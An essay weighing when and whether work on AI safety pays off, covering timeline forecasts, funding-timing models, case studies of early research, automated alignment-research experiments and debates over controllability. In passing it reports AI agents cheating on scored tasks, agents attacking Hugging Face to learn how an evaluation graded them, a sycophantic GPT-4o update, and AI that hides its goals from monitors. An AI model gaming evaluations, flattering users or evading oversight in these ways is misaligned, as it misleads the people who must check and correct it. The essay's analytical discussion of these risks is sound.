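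The first model takes the amount of future work as given. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially by attracting more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work that people have ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been for as long as the growth lasts. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher is worth the same whether the solution is due in 10 years or 50. The date therefore drops out, along with n and r, and what remains is:

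v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

Here h is the work that people have already done on a problem. The researchers' median for h(L)/h(S) was 3, meaning past work had been three times as useful for late arrival as for early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

These figures rest on very few opinions:

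| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. If only one input to the first model changes and the others stay at their medians, only r(L)/r(S) can reverse the result. When r(L)/r(S) is at its lowest estimate of 1.4, the model's result falls from 3.3 to 0.46.

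The assumption of logarithmic returns matters about as much. AI safety was a young field in 2015, and if its returns followed a square root, an extra unit of work on a problem that had received ten times as much work would be worth about a third as much, instead of a tenth. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of return could substantially change his conclusions, and he did not take the results at face value. He concluded only that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and that people might be neglecting the possibility that AI would arrive early.

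He also suspected that they had a bad reason to neglect it. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, anyone who prepares for that will probably look silly afterwards, and few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time.

### The same models with 2026 numbers

Forecasts have changed enough since 2015 to justify rerunning the models. A straight line between the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 25% date of 2039 and its median of 2050 gives about a 41% chance of AGI by 2046. Accounting for the one-in-five chance of no AGI this century lowers this to 33% and leaves 47% for the rest of the century. So p(S)/p(L) is about 0.7, three times the 2015 median.

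There is no comparable survey for the other ratios. Keeping their 2015 medians shows the effect of the new forecast alone. But much safety research now studies large language models, which makes it more relevant to systems that arrive soon. The last column therefore assumes that past work is twice as useful for early arrival as for late, and it cuts r(L)/r(S) from 10 to 3. The factor of two and the new ratio of 3 are both guesses for illustration.

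| | 2015 medians | New forecast only | New forecast, new guesses about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Result for direct work | 3.3 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| Result for growth | 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.35 |

Direct work on early arrival comes out ahead in every column. With the new forecast, that would reverse only if r(L)/r(S) fell below about 0.95, meaning that people do less useful work in total if AI comes late than if it comes soon. That could happen if most current work becomes obsolete, but people would also have decades longer to do more.

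The growth model favours early arrival if h(L)/h(S) is above about 1.4 and late arrival if it is below. That ratio is very hard to estimate. Research on language models, for example, counts towards both problems if the AI of 2060 descends from them, but mostly towards early arrival if LeCun is right that they are a dead end. Forecasts settle the question only for people with short timelines. Someone who puts 90% on the next 20 years and 9% on the following 50 has a p(S)/p(L) of 10, and gets a result of 5 from the growth model even with the guess of 0.5 for h(L)/h(S).

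Twenty years is also a very wide definition of "soon" when informed people disagree about whether to expect dramatic change in 2027 or 2045. Cotton-Barratt chose the boundary for convenience and invited others to move it. If it moves to 2039, the panel's figures give 20% before and 60% after, a ratio of one third. With his other medians, the direct model then gives 5 and the growth model gives exactly 1. So the case for aiming direct work at early arrival holds even after a fairly large change in the boundary, while the growth model gives no stable answer.

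### One funder or many

Donors face a similar choice about when to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, presents a more elaborate model for them. The model assumes that a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies develop AGI, or save the money and earn a return. More research and influence make success more likely, but along an S-shaped curve, so the first spending barely helps, the next part helps a great deal, and spending after that adds little. A program then searches for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success, given a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

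They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. If making AGI safe is hard, the best rate for the 2020s is about 35% a year if the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2030, but only about 8% if it is 2040. The rates differ because of the S-shaped curve, since only a funder with plenty of time can save enough to reach the steep part. The best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending whatever the capital earned.

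The model is also relevant to whether funders should wait for a warning. If the funder learns six months ahead that AGI is coming and can spend a tenth of the money in that time, the outcome is 36% better than with no warning. But the possibility of a warning increased the best amount to spend beforehand, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. This result is one of the less reliable ones, because the equations let returns to spending diminish at different rates before and after the warning, in a way that makes the comparison depend on whether money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars.

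A more basic problem is that the model assumes a single funder. Real donors have to guess what other donors will do, and others may change their plans in response, so the best schedule for all the money together may not be the best for any one donor. If a large foundation has already decided to spend heavily this year, for instance, a small donor might do more good by saving, even though donors as a group should spend faster. One defence is that a single foundation supplied most of the money when the model came out, so treating the funders as one was roughly right.

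The model also assumes that saved money grows smoothly. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, as one of the field's crucial funders less than three weeks before the exchange went bankrupt. Anyone who advises donors to wait should allow for the chance that the money will not be there later.

A person choosing a career is in the same position as a small donor, because how much they can add depends on what thousands of others are about to do. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Cook and Corlouer tried to predict their choices.

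### What became of early work

Ord's guess about nearsightedness is hard to test, but some safety research from around the time of his essay is now old enough to judge.

The best-known success is learning from human preferences. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train an AI system on a goal that nobody could easily write down. A person looked at pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to what they wanted. A second system learned to predict those choices and rewarded the first accordingly, which taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Paul Christiano, the lead author, had been writing about training AI on human approval since 2014, and other computer scientists had experimented with human feedback before that. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

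So some early research was directly useful within about five years. It is less clear how much the early start on safety mattered, because companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions and might have developed the method anyway. Ord named this as one of the ways early work could be wasted. The method also helped make AI products popular, which some people who worry about AI count against it.

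*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, described practical difficulties with machine learning, including systems that earn a high score in ways their designers did not intend. Developers still struggle with that problem. The early work also produced people who knew the subject, such as Dario Amodei, one of the paper's lead authors, who now runs Anthropic.

Other work has found much less use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, studied the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, which it called agent foundations. *Superintelligence Risk Project*, a review of the field, describes this as the best-known approach. AI companies went on to train large neural networks, and they do not appear to use MIRI's mathematics to make them safe. MIRI has since turned mainly to campaigning for limits on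 AI development. A supporter of agent foundations could reply that it was meant for AI far more capable than today's, so it is too soon to call it a failure.

These few prominent examples don't cover the whole field, so they cannot show whether early research lost nine tenths of its value. But they fit Ord's general point, because the research that proved useful dealt with kinds of machine learning that already existed, while research meant for AI of an unknown design has had little effect so far.

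AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked in other fields for past efforts with six features that seem to make success unlikely. The danger is new, few leading scientists are worried about it, and predicting it depends on complicated reasoning. The remedy is useful for little else, people get little feedback on whether it works, and they act at least fifteen years ahead of the danger. Some people suspect that AI safety has all six features.

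One of the better matches was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb and several years before anyone discovered fission. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Katja Grace studied the case for MIRI, whose *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. Nobody had independently checked them. It is unclear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

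He had somewhat more success in 1939, when he and other physicists urged their colleagues not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and MIRI credits its publication with prompting several powers to start weapons programmes. According to *Scientists with a secret*, an article in *Physics Today*, physicists did not achieve fairly complete censorship until over a year after that first attempt. Grace thought the secrecy probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered, because the project was far behind for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up a committee on uranium, but this does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

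Szilárd foresaw the weapon, its approximate power and its importance in a war with Germany, so he was not very nearsighted. He still changed little, because other people made the decisions. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report which argues that scientists who want to affect such decisions reliably must be the ones making them. He is not fully convinced, but he accepts that they need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. This gives some support to Ord's advice to build political influence early. Ord (2022) takes only hints from the history of the bomb, since the same process might turn out differently a second time.

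A second case study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), examines a meeting that people often cite as a success. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating dangerous microbes, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and everyone did. At the conference, held in California in February 1975, participants wrote safety guidelines under which the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

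The dangers discussed at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. The conference also provides little evidence about acting decades ahead, because the risks came from experiments that researchers were already planning. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. But the conference did make laboratories safer. Researchers from other fields had been moving into molecular biology without training in handling microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn.

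## The argument that it is too late to start

The timing objection now also comes in reverse. A student who starts a doctorate in AI safety may finish it after AI has already transformed the world, or after AI systems have learned to do the research themselves. The argument has three premises:

1. A newcomer needs several years of training to do useful safety work.
2. Before the training ends, either transformative AI will have arrived or AI systems will do safety research better than the newcomer could.
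3. Whatever the newcomer does after that will make little difference.

Some people argue that it is too late to start. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though forecasters use different thresholds.

This objection requires dangerous AI to be close, so it contradicts the older one, which requires it to be far off. It is also narrower, since it is most persuasive against long training, such as a doctorate, and has little force against jobs that someone could learn in a few months. It gives people who can already do the work a reason to hurry.

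### Planning for a date nobody knows

Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 has good reason to accept the second premise, but Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that nobody should be that sure.

He points out that well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years. To settle on a narrow range, you have to think that the people who disagree with you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, although among equals that happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

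The forecasters themselves are also less certain than the dates people quote from them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is one of the best-known people with short timelines. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but that he gave only a 27% chance of the milestone being reached by then. Ord's own forecast is broader still:

| | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | Ord |
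|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and double the pace of science and technology |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years from March 2026 |

The difference comes partly from the milestones. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still lack the experience to run Apple. He thought it could need six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job.

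Ord's argument from disagreement works only if the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge. An Anthropic employee who has seen the evidence that the company redacted from METR's report may have good grounds for a narrower range of dates. A student choosing a degree has not seen that evidence, so to justify a narrower range they would have to explain why they trust one group of forecasters so much more than the others. But disagreement alone does not determine how wide the range should be, and the probability Ord gives to dates a century away is his own judgement.

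Ord still gave a median of 2038 in July, and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### What it costs to be late

Ord uses a simple calculation to decide whether a slow project is still worth doing:

expected value = value if the project pays off in time × probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then

He uses a book as his example, allowing about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for readers to act on it. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AI might be too close. People who work on those risks now tell him that it inspired them to start.

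The same calculation works for a doctorate that finishes at the end of 2032. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029 and another 35% before January 2033, so the doctorate keeps 37% of its value. Ord does not give his own figure for 2032, but a straight line between his 20% for early 2031 and his 50% for 2038 gives about 28% by January 2033, so on his forecast the doctorate keeps about 72%.

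A doctorate pays off mostly in the years after it ends, so the discount on the later work is larger:

| When the work pays off | Value left on Ord's forecast | Value left on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | About 90% | 72% |
| January 2033 | About 72% | 37% |
| January 2037 | About 55% | 24% |

These discounts are smaller than the phrase "too late" suggests. To match useful work the student could do immediately, work that pays off in January 2033 has to be about 1.4 times as valuable on Ord's forecast, or 2.7 times on Kokotajlo's. For work that pays off in 2037, the figures are 1.8 and 4.2. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

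The calculation treats work as fully valuable before transformative AI arrives and worthless afterwards. This undervalues a doctorate, because students publish research before they graduate. Ord also expects transformative AI to disrupt slow plans, which is not quite the same as making them worthless.

But the calculation doesn't account for AI safety becoming less neglected, which would make later work less valuable. Ord expects this to happen, and says it can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. If returns are logarithmic and the total amount of safety work doubles by 2033, an hour of work will then be worth half as much. That would reduce the 72% to 36%, and the 37% to about 18%.

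Slow projects can make up for such losses when they grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. These examples show how large the reward can be, but not how often to expect it, because Ord chose projects that succeeded. They also had time to succeed because transformative AI did not arrive first.

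### Whether there is more to gain if AI comes soon

A person can also compare how much good their work would do if AI came early or late. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, disputes the common assumption that people should concentrate on early arrival because few others will have had time to prepare for it. Its rough research note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

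For work meant to stop AI from taking over, Forethought multiplies two quantities:

reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

The second quantity matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if something else goes badly wrong. To estimate it, the two authors each multiplied the chances of avoiding four other failures: a tiny group seizing power, another catastrophe such as a war, people with bad values ending up in charge, and people with decent values still making poor collective choices. One author's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21 on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. The same author's result for 2035 was 0.27.

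On these estimates, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027. A fast transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while a very late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Anyone comparing the two would also have to allow for how likely each date is.

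Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists may well be able to do that. They can start today, many of them know people at the leading companies, and the field is less crowded now than it will be later. It advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, but a funder with more time can build organisations and train people. There may also be a period when funders can buy research done by AI systems that are capable and still under control.

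The inputs are two people's guesses, as the note says. One author gave a 65% chance that people with good enough values would be in charge in the 2035 case, while the other gave about 20%. Their ratios are closer, but they had discussed the arguments with each other, so the agreement is weak support. The note also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The first author's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, which makes late arrival look somewhat worse than the guesses imply.

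A newcomer is in neither of the groups that Forethought advises. Someone who cannot do useful work before 2029 can contribute almost nothing if the crucial year is 2027, no matter how much an expert could achieve. They can make a difference only if AI takes longer, so they should choose their training for those later dates.

Ord gives similar advice, but to the whole field. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may be preparing for it too exclusively. He told Wiblin that he rejects advising everyone to choose only work that produces results within a year or two. He would have some people specialise in early arrival and others in late arrival, so that they do not all bet on the same timing.

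### If AI does the research first

AI systems might take over safety research some time before they transform the world. Two studies from August 2026 tested how close they are to taking over that research, and both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the model ten known faults in AI systems to fix, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, applied it to a small AI model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the small model's original results and perfect results on three to five public tests. The agents could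 not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at other tasks.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their best method also improved results on a test they had not been trying to pass. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and for all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

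Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing their scores, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. Because the scores are noisy, the best of those attempts also partly reflects luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better resources, might have done better than the 28 in this study.

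Another result is more discouraging for someone who hopes to direct AI agents doing research. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new groups of agents human ideas to start from, and these groups did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. But all the groups had first read the published research, and 98% of the methods they tried to correct the fault of agreeing with users relied on one published technique. The agents still relied on people's ideas, even though they did not need a person to choose among them.

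In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that had no score to improve. Each was the central question of a paper that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but was not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

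The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. AI reviewers then found many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed direction. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its budget too quickly but otherwise failed in much the same way.

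Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team, including two of its leaders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have released the reviews and as much of the other material as they could. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

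The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the difference probably lies mostly in the tasks. Claude was very good at raising a score that people had defined, but poor at deciding what was worth finding out or when to start again. Wiblin makes the related point in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that writing code is only one part of AI companies' research, and that it takes up less of their employees' time as AI does more of it. The messier parts could remain difficult for AI for many years.

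One conclusion is that human safety research will soon lose much of its value. Beginners often start with small, well-defined projects, such as reducing a known fault on a public test, and agents can now do some of those for a few dollars an hour. Agents may later do the harder parts too. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use those judgments to train better AI researchers. Nobody knows yet whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers in the test were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

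The opposite conclusion is that people who can direct and check AI research will become more valuable. Claude agents produced 1,600 methods, which is a great deal for people to evaluate, and 39 of them involved some form of cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes a worse problem. Some safety questions have no clear test of success, so AI systems doing the research could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. More supervisors will not help much if they all miss the same mistakes, so this is less an argument for more researchers than for researchers with unusually good judgement.

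The evidence so far supports the second conclusion better for checking than for directing, since human directions did not improve the agents' scores. It also suggests that the value of a doctorate depends on what the student learns. If the student learns only to carry out well-defined experiments, the deadline is when AI can do them, and the percentages calculated from the arrival of transformative AI are too generous. A student who learns to judge research may have longer, but probably has to do a lot of research to learn how. Ord told Wiblin that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. A student who hands over most of a doctorate could finish with more papers but less of the judgement that employers would still need.

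## Whether work on AI safety can reduce the risk

Good timing only matters if safety work can change what happens. People who doubt that it can often say that nothing can be done, but they may mean any of three things:

- Developers will solve the problem anyway, so extra work is unnecessary.
- Nobody can solve the problem, so the work is futile.
- Attempts to solve the problem make the danger worse.

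Someone who thinks developers will solve the problem can stop worrying about it, but someone who thinks nobody can solve it has a reason to stop people from building such systems at all.

### Will developers solve it anyway?

Companies want to sell AI that does what customers ask. As 80,000 Hours puts the argument, nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner, so the market may push developers to prevent such behaviour.

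In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

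They also describe social media as a case where the market did not work so well. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but it is much harder to show that a social media feed has harmed someone, and social media companies have arguably paid too little attention to safety. An AI system that hid its goals would be an extreme version of this problem, because it would look like a good product to customers and developers until it was too late.

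The market can help cause faults in AI models as well as help fix them. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users absurdly, and their complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. But OpenAI later explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers have more power over an AI system than anyone has over another person, because they can inspect its inner workings, control everything it sees and directly alter the network that produces its behaviour. They also argue that training should discourage anything that doesn't help with the task, and that "secret murder plots aren't actively useful" for it. In their view, each generation of controllable AI can then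 help people control the next. They put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%.

Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that an AI system that learns as it works may change after the tests are over. Belrose answered that testers could let it learn in many environments and watch what happened. They could also interrupt its reasoning or go back to an earlier version, which nobody can do with a human.

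In the same discussion, Sam Marks pointed out that training rewards what looks good to the people judging a system, which may not be what they want. The system might earn a higher score by learning to make subtle mistakes that its judges miss. In that case, the training that Belrose and Pope expect to remove deception would encourage it.

Ryan Greenblatt accepted that the process could continue indefinitely if each generation of AI reliably made the next one share its aims. But developers might achieve only something weaker, such as monitoring each new system closely enough to use its work safely. If every AI smarter than humans secretly opposed us and waited for a task that nobody could check, monitoring could produce a lot of useful research and still fail when that task came. Greenblatt was somewhat optimistic that AI could speed up safety research enough if people could delay the most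 dangerous systems by one to three years.

Belrose and Pope's points about inspection and control are good reasons to expect people to manage systems they can understand and check, but weaker reasons for confidence about systems whose work nobody can judge. This seems to be the main weakness in their argument. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also objects that first scientific theories often fail, and that in this case people would die before they could correct the theory.

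Safety work would still be necessary even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1%. 80,000 Hours argues that if you were boarding a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, you would certainly want people working to make it safer. This comparison assumes that engineers know how to improve the plane. The equivalent assumption about AI is reasonable if Belrose and Pope are right that AI is easy to control.

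Saying that the problem will be solved anyway also overlooks some of the work needed to solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI an engineering problem, but engineers still have to solve it. They credit technical safety research with many useful ideas, including AI judges that check proposed actions and systems that learn when to ask a human for help, and they want more funding for research on risks. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that he was glad people were studying threats to humanity's existence. If people like these solve the problem, their work will have been necessary, though a newcomer can still ask how much one more person would add.

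The two camps disagree partly about what would count as a solution. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on limiting what AI systems can do, for example by giving them access only to what they need. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough if the systems have the wrong aims. The 2026 incidents show that control can fail even when a company has strong commercial reasons to maintain it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But people discovered the attack and could respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of normal accidents would predict.

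### Can anybody prove that control is impossible?

Some computer scientists think the problem has no solution, and a few offer proofs. The best known comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. It builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every possible program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will finish or run forever. The proof about harm goes roughly like this:

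1. Suppose there were a checker that could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P and put it in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm. Build a new program that runs this simulation and then harms somebody if P finishes.
3. The new program is harmful if P finishes and harmless if P runs forever.
4. So the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved to be impossible. The checker therefore cannot exist.

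This rules out a checker that works on every program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Consider two short programs:

- **Countdown.** Start with any positive whole number. Subtract 1 again and again, and stop at 0.
- **Collatz.** Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Repeat, and stop at 1.

Countdown always stops, because the number gets smaller by 1 each time and must reach 0. Nobody knows whether Collatz always stops, although mathematicians have worked on it for decades. A developer who needs a program that is certain to stop can use Countdown and reject Collatz. Turing's result means that no single method can determine whether a program stops for every possible program, but developers can choose which programs they run.

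Engineers can also put a program that nobody understands inside one that they do understand. For example, an AI system in an insulin pump could recommend each dose. A few lines of ordinary code would then deliver the recommended dose or five units, whichever is smaller, and wait at least four hours before the next dose. Engineers can prove that this code never orders more than five units at a time, no matter how the AI reaches its recommendations. Programmers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, to check code written by AI.

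This approach has serious limits. Five units of insulin could still hurt a patient who needed none, and "never harm humanity" is far harder to specify than a maximum dose. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never deceive its users. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that strict containment is infeasible because it would require simulating a program whose input might be as complex as the state of the world. These limits are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises certainty, but they don't rule out making a catastrophe less likely through testing and monitoring.

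Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for a broader kind of impossibility in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and drives to a rest stop.
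- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

A self-driving car that obeys orders literally is dangerous, but the more it uses its own judgement, the less its passenger controls it. Yampolskiy thinks people can't have both complete control and complete safety. He also describes a paradox in which an AI system ordered to disobey can't obey that order without also breaking it. This shows that no system can obey every possible order, though a system that ignored such an order would still be useful.

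Yampolskiy's more worrying point is that even a very small failure rate will eventually produce a failure, so he has compared a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. The arithmetic is right, but partial success still matters. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of getting through a century, and halving the yearly risk raises that to about 61%. And if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, people could still try to prevent anyone from building one.

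### Research may not be ready in time

The research institute MIRI is nearly as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, but for a different reason. MIRI (2024) says researchers are very unlikely to solve the problem before people build AI that is smarter than humans and lose control of it, though it does not claim that the problem is impossible to solve. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI believes people understand far less about controlling such systems than they will need to, and that most researchers avoid the central difficulties or assume them away. It is also critical of its own work. In 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that a research programme MIRI had begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

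MIRI turned to policy and public argument rather than giving up. It now wants an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand much more about it. If governments aren't ready for that, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

MIRI had known about this option for years but had thought a technical solution was more likely than such an agreement. By 2023 it had less hope of a technical solution, and the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. At one US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI still thinks its policy work is very unlikely to save humanity, but it thinks every other plan it knows of is even less likely to succeed.

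Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in the same document. She thought MIRI's comparative advantage was research, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. For the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading scientists and AI company leaders than from substantial new regulation.

MIRI's failures are only weak evidence about other people's research, especially because it concentrated on unusual and very theoretical questions. Its claim is hard to test otherwise, because a method that works on today's AI might stop working when people can no longer judge what the AI produces. 80,000 Hours, which is more optimistic, accepts that this could happen to training based on human ratings. It is hopeful about methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can more easily see which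 is telling the truth.

The chance of an agreement is also hard to assess. Politicians have talked about AI risk much more since 2023, but governments have not agreed to stop, and in 2026 individual companies paused only briefly. Someone who accepts MIRI's whole argument therefore has little reason for confidence in any approach. But the argument still gives them a reason to work on policy, and computer scientists could help build an off switch by finding ways to detect very large training runs.

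### Does safety work make things worse?

MIRI's history is part of the evidence for this objection. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. It changed its aim around 2003. People who worried about advanced AI have also helped three of the companies now racing to build it get started. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that MIRI had helped to organise. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if one company controlled advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival partly because of concerns about safety.

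Safety techniques have also helped companies sell AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment has been "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models, and training on human preferences helped turn these models into ChatGPT. Better products attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more powerful systems. On this view, research that makes AI more obedient may also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

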